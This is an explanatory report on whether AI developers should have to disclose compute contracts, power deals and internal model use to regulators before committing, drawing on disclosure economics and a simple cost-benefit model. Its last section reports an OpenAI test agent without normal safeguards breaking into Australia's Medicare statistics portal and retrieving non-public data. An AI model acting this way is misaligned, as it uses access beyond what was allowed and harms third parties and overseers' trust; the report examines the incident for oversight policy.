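# Compelled Disclosure of Private AI Deals and Compute Use to Regulators Before Any Dispute

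## Private AI deals, computing power and how regulators hear of them

In AI regulation, compelled disclosure is a legal duty on companies that build AI systems to give a government body information they would otherwise keep private. The duty can cover their contracts for chips, electricity, technology and staff, and the large computations they run. Companies may have to report at different times, the earliest being before they sign a contract or start a computation, when nobody has yet complained or sued. US law already requires such early reporting for large mergers. Whether regulators need it for AI contracts and computing power is an open question.

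### Developers, clouds and training runs

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build models, which are software that learns patterns from data. A model does most of this learning in a training run, in which specialised chips process enormous datasets and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs improve. The computing power involved is usually called compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers also need compute after training, every time someone uses the model.

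Cloud providers own data centres and rent out the computing power inside them. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop their own AI. All three were also designing AI chips that customers could rent but not buy, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department.

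An ordinary business pays for cloud services as it uses them. Frontier AI developers need too much computing power for that, and chips are scarce enough that some developers have reportedly waited months for them, so they reserve capacity in advance. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which means guessing demand for products that may not exist yet. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has called the range of possible needs a "cone of uncertainty". Google and Microsoft can pay for data centres themselves, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others. Developers and cloud providers negotiate the terms privately. FTC staff found that some developers received discounts well above certain advertised ones, but could not say how these compared with what other large customers had negotiated.

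The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* puts Anthropic's commitments to compute and chips at $895.4 billion through 2045, most of which the company cannot back out of. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended share-sale document of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, with $70.7 billion due within a year of the end of September.

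### The kinds of private deal

In a cloud commitment tied to investment, a cloud provider invests in a developer, and the developer promises to spend money on that provider's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. By early 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud; by late 2026 the commitment had grown to $110 billion. Sometimes the supplier offers the customer its own equity instead. Business Standard's *Anthropic signs $11.6 billion, seven-year AI computing deal with Akamai* describes a contract in which Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, gave Anthropic the right to buy Akamai shares.

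Chip supply deals reduce or remove the cloud provider's role. Anthropic now buys chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for data centres that other companies will run. It also owes about $161.2 billion on largely non-cancelable equipment leases related to Broadcom, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), which relies on Reuters' reporting.

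Private AI deals have more recently extended to power supply. In late September 2026, Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas-powered generators totaling 1.7 gigawatts. According to Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power* (2026), Anthropic first considered buying electricity from the supplier, OnePWR Solutions, then took over the supplier's equipment orders to get more control.

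In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires its leaders and engineers, while the start-up survives as a separate legal entity. Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to the coding start-up Windsurf on these terms, one of several cases in the National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*. US antitrust agencies review most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million before they close. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With "acqui-hiring" In The Tech Sector* explains that licence-and-hire deals often escape this review because nobody formally buys a company. The chipmaker Nvidia made a similar $20 billion deal with a rival designer, Groq, at the end of 2025. Groq made no antitrust filing, and Nvidia says it "did not acquire Groq", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*.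 By September 2026, roughly nine months after the companies agreed the deal, the Justice Department was looking into its structure (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*).

### One developer's decisions in order

Between the first contract and a public product, a developer passes several commitment points, after which a decision is hard to reverse. Anthropic is the easiest company to follow through these points because of the figures it has published.

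Anthropic is committed under most of its agreements once it signs, since about 80 percent of the obligations in its confidential draft prospectus were non-cancelable or payable whether or not it used the capacity. Use can follow much later. Anthropic signed with Akamai in September 2026 for computing that should start in the second half of 2027. But it can largely cancel its arrangement with SpaceX, which could cost it up to $84.5 billion, on 90 days' notice, so a regulator who learned of that contract a week after signing would have lost very little.

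A data centre's operator commits to a power supply well before the building is switched on, when it places firm orders for generators or agrees to pay for a grid connection. Gas turbine manufacturers have orders for more than 100 gigawatts and can make perhaps 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, so a company that gives up its place in the queue may wait a long time for another. The building itself is less of a commitment than it looks. One cloud provider told the FTC that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its AI partner ran out of money.

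Training begins when the developer starts the pre-training run. The company can still stop, but it would lose the chip time already used. The boundary is unclear because developers alternate between further training and testing until the model performs as they want, and the stages of development overlap. Any rule that depends on when training starts must therefore define that moment somewhat arbitrarily.

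Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, is the hardest stage to see from outside because no customer signs up and no product appears. The commitment point is the day staff begin to rely on the model for real work, because the code it has written and the research it has shaped stay in place even if staff later switch it off. This stage is not marginal. Tom's Hardware estimates that customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not publish how it divides capacity among these uses. Bengio and colleagues single out internally deployed systems as an area where the public and policymakers know especially little.

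Release is the last step. A developer that sells access through its own servers can later withdraw the model, but one that publishes the weights for download cannot get them back.

Signing the deal commits the most money, but it happens a year or more before the developer knows exactly what it will train. A report made at that stage can therefore include capacity and cost but little about the model.

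### Seven ways facts reach a regulator

| Channel | Who must act first | When the facts arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources (news, permits, satellite images) | A journalist, an analyst or the regulator's own staff | When someone notices, usually after signing |
| Voluntary reports | The company, by choice | When the company likes |
| Mandatory filings | The company, once an event named in law occurs | On the date the law sets, before or after commitment |
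| On-request powers | The regulator, which must know whom and what to ask | Weeks or months after the request |
| Incident reports | The company, after something goes wrong | After the harm or near miss |
| Whistleblowers | An employee or contractor | Unpredictably, if at all |
| Discovery | Someone who brings a case | After the dispute has begun |

The generator purchase is a fair example of how private deals become public. The parties agreed in late September, and the *Financial Times* reported it about six weeks later, on 8 November. According to The News International's *Anthropic secures major generator deal for AI data centers*, neither company commented and the report did not include where the generators would go. A regulator reading the news that day would have known the price and capacity but little about the purpose.

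Voluntary reporting has grown. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. These plans are general and need not mention any contracts.

Outsiders have learned most about AI contracts from a mandatory filing that has nothing to do with AI safety. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a prospectus, on a form called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) uses that document to show how far Anthropic had committed itself ahead of demand. OpenAI filed a draft confidentially and then postponed its sale, so the public has no equivalent document for it. Occasionally, details of a contract come from the other party's filing. The investment firm InterCapital traces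 the first details of Anthropic's SpaceX contract to SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026.

Regulators' powers to request information are strong, but an agency can hardly use them to ask about a deal it has never heard of. The FTC can order a company to answer written questions even when it suspects no offence. It used this power to study three AI partnerships, which it chose from press reports, and published its findings a year after sending the orders.

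Incident reports and discovery both come only after something has gone wrong. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over documents. A regulator that is not in the case may never see those documents, particularly if the judge seals the record. A whistleblower can speak up before any harm occurs, or before a contract is signed. Some regulators would probably learn of a worrying plan in no other way, but no regulator can count on an employee coming forward.

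### What pre-commitment disclosure means

Pre-commitment disclosure is a duty to report a deal or a planned use of computing power to a regulator before the company has bound itself to the deal or begun the use. Voluntary reports fall outside this definition. A company that files a week after signing an unconditional contract has filed too late, even if the filing is complete. The duty is only to report, and whether the regulator can then block the deal or the use is a separate matter.

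Premerger notification, the US duty to report large mergers to the antitrust agencies before they close, fits the definition if the commitment point is the closing rather than the signing of the merger agreement. Anthropic's prospectus reached a regulator under a legal duty and describes the contracts at length, but it does not fit because the company had already signed them.

Anthropic's prospectus shows why telling a regulator differs from publishing to everyone. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC. Reuters reported details of the draft in September despite the confidentiality. The public version followed on 26 October, nearly five months after the announcement, and gave no total for the company's computing commitments (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). Journalists calculated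 their own totals, with *Fortune* reaching up to $750 billion and MarketWatch up to $807 billion. Anthropic supplied the figure in its November amendment, nine days before its shares began trading on 19 November (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

Pre-commitment disclosure is triggered by a plan, so a company must report even when nothing is wrong and nobody suspects that anything will be. Under incident reporting, a company with a clean record would have nothing to send, because companies report only after an event. Pre-commitment disclosure also differs from discovery because no opponent has to bring a case and work out which documents to demand.

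### Which regulator

"Regulator" covers several bodies with separate jobs. In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division examine whether a deal harms competition, and state utility commissions oversee what power companies charge. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees regional grids. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Because the orders went to grid operators rather than AI companies, the answers will cover connections and costs, not what developers plan to compute. AI safety offices, which are newer, focus on what models can do and how developers guard against misuse. Most of what companies do about these risks is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including some US states, have begun to require parts of it by law.

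Other countries add more bodies. The British, EU and French competition authorities all took an interest in Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

A single purchase can matter to several of these bodies for unrelated reasons. A utility commission may see 1.7 gigawatts of generators as a sign of less demand on the local grid, while the SEC would care about the $3.4 billion liability. An AI safety office might treat the same order as an early sign of how much computing the company expects to run, but only if the law requires that office to receive the report too.

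## What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Companies nearly always know more about their business than their regulators do. Economists call this information asymmetry when the missing facts would matter to the regulator's decisions. A regulator of AI developers may lack facts about a model it knows exists, be unable to watch what the company does, or not know that a model or deal exists at all. A rule that fixes one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

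### Facts, conduct and existence

Facts about a released model are the easiest to get, because everyone knows the model exists and only the details are missing. Bengio and colleagues list what developers know and outsiders usually do not: which data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. They accept that companies have decent reasons for keeping training data private, such as protecting intellectual property and the model's security. The same secrecy can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Training data also matter for safety, since researchers have found that filtering them can keep a model from learning about biological threats. Outsiders can hardly repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

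*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas". These include how developers acquire data, handle safety and security, and test models before release, as well as the models' effects after release. A regulator can fill most of these gaps by asking, if the law requires the company to answer truthfully.

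Asking the developer helps much less when the problem is conduct. A developer may have an excellent written plan that limits who can alter a model, but no outsider would see an engineer ignore it to meet a deadline. If the regulator asks whether staff follow the plan, it gets another statement from the company. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes the general problem of an owner who hires an agent and cannot see how hard the agent works. Nobody can enforce a contract that specifies effort, so the owner has to tie pay to something visible, such as profit. A regulator can similarly impose fines or liability when harm occurs, and it can also try to make the conduct visible. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

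Rewarding results works only if good results are evidence of effort, and Milgrom gives an example where they are not. Suppose luck adds either 0 or 1 to profit, and effort adds anything up to 0.9. A profit of 1.0 then means good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 means bad luck and a little effort, so the owner may sensibly pay more for the smaller profit. Similarly, if serious AI accidents are rare, careful and careless developers will both usually have clean records, and a regulator that judges by outcomes will learn little about how careful each developer is.

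Questions and fines do not help when the regulator has never heard of the model or contract. For models, the main case is internal deployment. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. For deals, Anthropic's generator order is typical, since a regulator had nothing to ask about until the press reported it. In such cases the company has to come forward, which in practice means a legal duty tied to an event that the company can recognise but the regulator cannot see. Such duties include registration of developers or models and pre-commitment disclosure.

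### The argument that silence gives the game away

Before requiring disclosure, legislators might ask whether companies would disclose voluntarily. Economic theory has a surprisingly strong argument that they would, even when the news is bad.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100, and they know the seller has counted. The seller cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples later, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six. Because buyers always assume the worst that fits his words, he does best by telling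 them everything. This holds even for a monopolist, who has no honest competitor to expose him.

Milgrom reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. His examples of interested parties include salesmen and regulated firms. Economists call the process unravelling. The best type discloses to stand out from the rest, which makes those still silent look worse, so the next best has a reason to disclose too, and so on down.

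In a hypothetical example, five developers have safety levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A regulator deciding how closely to supervise them rates each developer that discloses at its true level and each silent developer at the average level of the silent group. Each developer wants to maximize its rating minus any loss from disclosing.

| Levels still silent | How the regulator judges them | Who gains by speaking if it is free | Who gains by speaking if it costs 0.8 |
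|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 (gets 3.2) and 5 (gets 4.2) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 (gets 2.2) |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Nobody (2 would get 1.2) |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody | Not reached |

When disclosure is free, every developer except the worst gains by disclosing, and the regulator can infer the worst one's level from its silence. If disclosure costs 0.8, levels 3, 4 and 5 disclose, while levels 1 and 2 stay silent and the regulator treats both as 1.5. If all the developers start out silent, a cost above 2 would keep them silent, since even the level 5 developer gains only 2 by showing that it is above the average of 3.

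The case where disclosure is costly has a second stable outcome. If the regulator had assumed from the start that any silent developer was at level 1, the level 2 developer would have disclosed, because it would get 1.2 instead of 1. So a suspicious regulator can get more disclosure than a trusting one when the cost of disclosure is the same.

Grossman concluded that the government has no reason to require disclosure where it costs nothing. He also thought disclosure laws could do harm. If a law demands every "material" fact, sellers can be sued over anything they leave out, so they give buyers so much paper that the useful facts get lost. But he said the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and advised readers to view his policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

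A mandate is not automatically justified when cost keeps some developers silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this literature, reports the theoretical result that when cost is the only reason for silence, a legal duty makes society spend too much on disclosure. In the illustration, forcing the last two developers to disclose would cost them 1.6 between them and would not by itself make anyone safer. But the result comes from markets in which buyers and sellers bear the consequences. A safety regulator must also consider bystanders, and it probably cares more about telling a 1 from a 2, the two developers that voluntary disclosure leaves lumped together, than a 4 from a 5.

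### Testing the conditions on AI developers

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result and say that the unravelling could stop if any one of them fails. For AI, most of the trouble comes from four requirements: disclosure must not burden the developer much, outsiders must be able to check what is disclosed, and the audience must know there is something to disclose and react to silence.

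Sending a regulator a document costs a developer almost nothing, but it may lead to a leak to competitors or a lawsuit over training data. Kwon and Casper take the risk of leaks seriously, since information given to a government can get out through transparency laws or security breaches. A developer with good test results this year may also keep quiet because it fears setting a precedent and having to publish worse ones next year, a motive that Dranove and Jin describe for sellers generally.

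A legal duty to disclose can discourage a company from learning facts it could choose not to learn. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. A developer obliged to report every alarming test result might likewise run fewer tests. This is a good objection to compulsory reporting of test results, but a much weaker one to compulsory reporting of contracts and planned training runs, because a company can hardly avoid knowing what it is about to sign or how many chips it has set aside.

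Grossman's argument depends on claims that can be checked. He contrasts the number of apples, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Our model is safe" is like the doctor's claim. Developers themselves may not know whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge from training, and that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Safety also cannot be rated on a single scale from 1 to 5, as it is in the illustration, because a model may be hard to misuse for weapons and still leak private data. The price of a contract, the number of chips in it and their arrival date are much easier to check, and the supplier has its own copy of the contract.

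Grossman suggests that sellers offer a warranty when buyers cannot check quality. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss tells the client something about the chances of winning without having to prove it. An AI developer could in principle promise to pay for harm its models cause. This promise would be a weak signal at present because, as Bengio and colleagues find, such harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over many companies. The people harmed may also never have been customers, so they would hold no warranty.

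Shoppers punish a company's silence by paying less, but a regulator needs some way to treat a silent company worse, such as inspecting it more often. Without such powers, the regulator can't penalize the company for withholding information. Customers won't necessarily do so either, since many of the possible harms fall on other people.

Real audiences may also be less suspicious of silence than the theory needs. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested a simple version of the game in the laboratory. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, and on average they correctly predicted how the other side would respond. Many players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A regulator is presumably more expert than a laboratory volunteer, but it deals with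 few frontier developers and seldom learns what a silent one withheld, so its feedback is poor too.

Companies in the same industry may also share an interest in saying nothing. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. The news would have put people off smoking altogether. The safest AI developer might hold back frightening test results for the same reason.

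The unravelling argument assumes buyers know that the seller has the facts. The apple buyers know that there is a box and that the seller has counted the apples in it. Milgrom's version also assumes that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentioned the case in which the buyer cannot tell how many facts the seller has, but left it for later. Theorists who studied that case found that the unravelling breaks down, because a seller with bad news can pretend to have no news.

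A regulator may not know which companies have internal models to report. Suppose twenty companies could be running a powerful unreported model, one of them is, and all twenty are silent. If the regulator treats silence as an admission, it is wrong about nineteen. If it judges the silent companies by their average, the one with the model is hardly worse off than the rest. Outsiders know somewhat more about contracts. Everybody knows that Anthropic buys chips, so it could not plausibly pretend to have no suppliers, but an outsider cannot tell whether it is negotiating a new deal this month.

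The argument that silence is enough therefore works reasonably well for facts about released models that outsiders can check, but badly for the existence of internal models. It works only partly for contracts and computing plans. These are easy to check and the company always knows them, but outsiders may not know they exist.

### The circularity argument

Grossman partly anticipated this last problem. He thought a buyer who needed only a few specific facts would "simply ask", and that disclosure laws appear useful when a buyer has "no idea of what to ask". Many regulators have the power to ask, but Kwon and Casper argue that with internal AI systems this power can be impossible to use, for circular reasons. Their argument, set out as premises, is roughly as follows.

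1. A regulator can compel information only about companies and systems that the law covers.
2. Whether the law covers a system depends on facts such as how much compute went into training it, what it can do, what the company uses it for and whether the company has released it.
3. When a system is used only inside the company, nobody else has those facts.
4. The regulator cannot compel the company to hand them over until it has established that the law covers the system.

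A regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They argue that a company could break that law for years with a powerful internal system, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released it.

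The second premise is hard to dispute for any law with a threshold. But what a regulator may compel depends on how legislators write the power. The FTC, for instance, can put written questions to companies without first proving that a special AI law applies. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same power, which would remove the legal circularity. The regulator would still have to find out whom to ask, as the FTC did from the press.

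Outsiders already have some of the facts about the best-known companies. Kwon and Casper's own paper opens with public remarks by these companies' executives. Dario Amodei had said that AI wrote about 90 percent of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A regulator can tell from such remarks which companies to question. It could ask every company with a published safety plan to list all the models its staff use.

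A single letter would not be enough, though, because internal models can change all the time when no customer needs a stable version. Kwon and Casper imagine a system assessed in January whose developer retrains it and connects it to new tools daily through February, so that by March the assessment may describe a rather different system. The regulator would have to send its letter repeatedly, and a standing demand for regular answers is effectively a reporting duty. So although the circularity argument is weaker than it looks as a point about law, it is still a fairly convincing reason for some kind of automatic report.

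Kwon and Casper find that existing rules only partly close the gap between what developers and regulators know. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state, which gives it a list of companies but not of the systems they run internally. Some laws also require regular reports on internal use, but only in summary form, and the regulator cannot independently check them. Incident reports don't describe normal operations, so the regulator has no baseline to compare a failure with.

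### What outsiders can see anyway

Kwon and Casper mention leaks by employees but do not consider the physical and financial traces of large computations. These traces are a serious challenge to the claim that internal AI work gives off no signals, because training a frontier model takes many chips, which need buildings and power.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre under construction and roughly how big it is. They cannot show who has rented the chips inside, or whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' queries. Permits and grid applications add a location and a number of megawatts, but they may name a data centre operator or an energy company instead of the AI developer.

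Investor filings identify the developer, but they are written for people buying shares, as Anthropic's prospectus is. A safety regulator can learn little about any model from a list of payment obligations.

Of these signals, only staff leaks are likely to reveal that a particular internal model exists and what it can do. But Kwon and Casper point out that the employee has to notice a problem, realise that a regulator would care and accept the risk to their career. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, which lowers the career risk but doesn't help employees notice a problem or realise that a regulator would care.

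By combining physical and financial signals, a regulator can often identify which companies to ask about their computing capacity. The signals are much less useful for learning about a particular model running on that capacity, and a private licensing agreement may leave no physical trace. They also tend to come late, since a data centre becomes visible from above only once construction has begun.

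## Learning before a commitment and learning after it

Most signals that outsiders can see reach a regulator after the company has signed a deal. How much the delay matters depends on what the regulator could have done with the same facts a month or a year earlier.

### What changes on the day of signing

A hypothetical developer is about to sign a seven-year contract with a cloud provider, and one clause forbids the developer to run its models anywhere else. If a competition regulator objects to the draft, the lawyers strike out the clause and perhaps adjust the price. If the regulator objects a year after signing, the provider has already built a data centre in reliance on the clause. The regulator can ask a court to cancel the clause, but the provider will want to know who will pay for the building. A fine might discourage similar contracts but would leave this one in place. The regulator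 may therefore decide to tolerate the clause.

Old mergers are the usual example of learning after a commitment. Before 1976, some American companies merged quietly, and *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) repeats the old comparison between separating them and unscrambling eggs.

Before signing, the company has to explain to the regulator why it wants the clause. Once it has signed, it can point to the money it has spent, and a regulator that insists on a change will get the blame for the loss. This applies less to contracts that are easy to exit, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX.

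The advantage of waiting is that a regulator can see what the deal did. A regulator that acts early has to forecast, and will sometimes spoil a deal that would have harmed nobody. Any case for early reporting has to account for those mistakes.

### What lawsuits teach regulators

Discovery is already a powerful tool in American law for extracting private documents. *Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano 2020) argues that it does much of the regulating that agencies do in other countries. Congress left the enforcement of several major laws largely to private parties, who bring 98 percent of suits under the main federal law against employment discrimination and brought about 90 percent of federal antitrust cases between 1975 and 2012. Discovery gives these plaintiffs something close to an agency's power to subpoena documents or testimony. Companies expect discovery, so it affects how they operate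 and investigate themselves. Regulators also draw on what lawsuits uncover when they write new rules.

Discovery can also reach material that no filing would contain, such as the emails and meeting schedules that plaintiffs may get from defendants in a price-fixing case. Employees write those emails for each other rather than for a regulator, so discovery is a much better source than a filing for learning why a company signed a contract and who inside it had doubts.

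But a plaintiff gets the documents late. It must first have standing, meaning that the conduct injured it, and enough facts to write a complaint that a judge finds plausible. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case before handing anything over. Zambrano notes that this is awkward for victims of a cartel, since only the members know whether they conspired. Kwon and Casper found a similar circularity in the oversight of internal AI systems. An agency is better placed because it can demand documents before any lawsuit exists, and American courts let it do so out of little more than "official curiosity".

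Anyone trying to use discovery on AI contracts would face the same obstacles. A small developer that cannot get chips because a larger one has reserved them would have to find out about the reservation, show that it caused the shortage and identify a law that it broke. If the developer then sued under antitrust law, the documents it obtained would mostly concern competition, and a safety regulator would find training plans in them only by luck. A purchase like Anthropic's generators may never lead to a lawsuit, because both parties wanted it.

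Evidence can also disappear before a case begins. In a 1989 employment case that Zambrano cites, a dissenting Supreme Court justice pointed out that the employer had not kept the statistical records its workers needed. A report filed before signing at least creates a dated record.

The best answer to the complaint that discovery comes too late is that the threat of it works early. A manager who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the company's emails may behave better from the start. But this depends on the manager thinking a lawsuit is reasonably likely, which is plausible at an employer with thousands of staff and much less plausible at a developer with an unreleased model that only its own employees use.

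### When early filing pays

A simple model illustrates when it is worth making companies report deals before they sign. Its numbers are invented and can be read as millions of dollars.

Suppose that a share q of deals are harmful. Without early filing, the regulator later discovers a harmful deal with probability d and pays u to undo it. Otherwise the deal stands and does harm H. A harmful deal therefore costs d·u + (1−d)·H on average. With early filing, the regulator's review catches a harmful deal with probability r, and fixing it before signing costs only a. Filing costs k for every deal, harmful or not, including the company's paperwork and the regulator's reading time. Early filing pays when

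k < q·r·[d·u + (1−d)·H − a]

Suppose 5 percent of deals are harmful and review of early filings catches 80 percent of them. Without early filing, the regulator would later find 20 percent of them. Fixing a harmful deal early costs $10 million, undoing it later costs $100 million, and leaving it alone costs $150 million. Without early filing, a harmful deal therefore costs an average of $140 million (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 150), so catching one early saves $130 million. Early filing would catch a harmful deal in 4 percent of all deals (0.05 × 0.8), which saves an average of $5.2 million per deal, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

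| Change from the basic example | Filing pays below |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| Only 0.5 percent of deals are harmful | 0.52 |
| Review catches 20 percent of harmful deals instead of 80 | 1.3 |
| Undoing a deal costs 15 instead of 100 | 4.52 |
| The regulator later finds 90 percent of harmful deals | 3.8 |
| The regulator later finds 90 percent, and undoing one costs 15 | 0.74 |

The case for early filing depends on how common harmful deals are and how hard they are to reverse. The table also shows that easy reversal makes little difference if the regulator seldom finds the harmful deals. Early filing loses most of its value when the regulator is likely to find harmful deals later and can easily undo them.

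The model optimistically assumes that regulators never wrongly interfere with harmless deals. If they do so in 2 percent of harmless deals, at a cost of 50 each time, the mistakes add about 1 to the average cost of a filing. In the basic example, the benefits of early filing still comfortably exceed its costs. Where only 0.5 percent of deals are harmful, early filing would lose money even if the paperwork were free.

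The model leaves out companies that drop a bad deal because they would have to report it. Barrios and Wollmann describe evidence that close scrutiny deters some anticompetitive mergers. This deterrence could be worth more than catching bad deals in review.

Nobody has measured q for AI contracts, and a regulator can't get it from the model. But the potential harm H probably grows with the size of the deal, while the cost of a short report grows much less. So under the model, a rule that covers a few very large commitments is better than one that covers every cloud contract. The rule would also work better if staff had time to read the reports, because r falls when filings pile up.

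### The Medicare portal breach

A recent case shows how late a government can learn about a serious event inside an AI company. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

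Early on 19 June the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs the portal, uses for tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email and three months after the breach.

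Australia's deputy prime minister travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's Sam Altman about working together on AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying there was no notification "at all" of the breach until 10 September. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. OpenAI attributed the gap between finding the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

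The damage was small. The portal holds aggregate figures on health care use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Albanese calling the direct implications "minor" and the incident "completely unacceptable".

The tabled documents resemble those produced in discovery. They show in detail who knew what and when, and they became public on 23 November, five months after the breach, because a senator asked for them.

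### Which rule would have helped

This was an accident. A duty to report contracts would not have helped, since no contract was involved. Under a duty to report large planned computations, a regulator would have learned how much computing power OpenAI intended to use for testing, but nothing about one agent looking up Australian health statistics.

Reporting every test run in advance would be unreasonable. If one run in ten million were harmful and the other figures stayed the same as in the basic example, a filing would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about $10 per run. That limit is based on a harm of $150 million, far more than this breach seems to have caused.

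An incident-reporting deadline would have helped somewhat. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions new Australian laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and suggests that rules for AI companies could copy them. A 72-hour clock that started on 12 August would have required disclosure by 15 August, 26 days sooner. It would not have shortened the preceding 54 days, because OpenAI says it did not know about the breach until August, and a deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach gives it no reason to look harder for one.

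Deadlines also work only if organisations meet them, and Services Australia itself has a poor record of reporting on time. Federal auditors found that it reported 117 of its 165 notifiable data breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25 to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

An advance report on how OpenAI ran its tests might have helped. The company knew before June that it was giving agents without the normal safeguards access to live websites. A regulator that knew this could have asked whether anyone was watching the agents as they worked, or what happened when a website refused them access. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that companies should send the government regular updates on their evaluations, with attention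 to the steps agents take as well as the results.

However, a regulator reading such a report in May, without hindsight, might have filed it without acting on it. Because OpenAI is an American company, the report could well have gone to an American agency with no particular reason to think about Australian websites. The breach is therefore fairly good evidence for incident deadlines and closer monitoring of tests, but weak evidence for making companies report their deals before signing.

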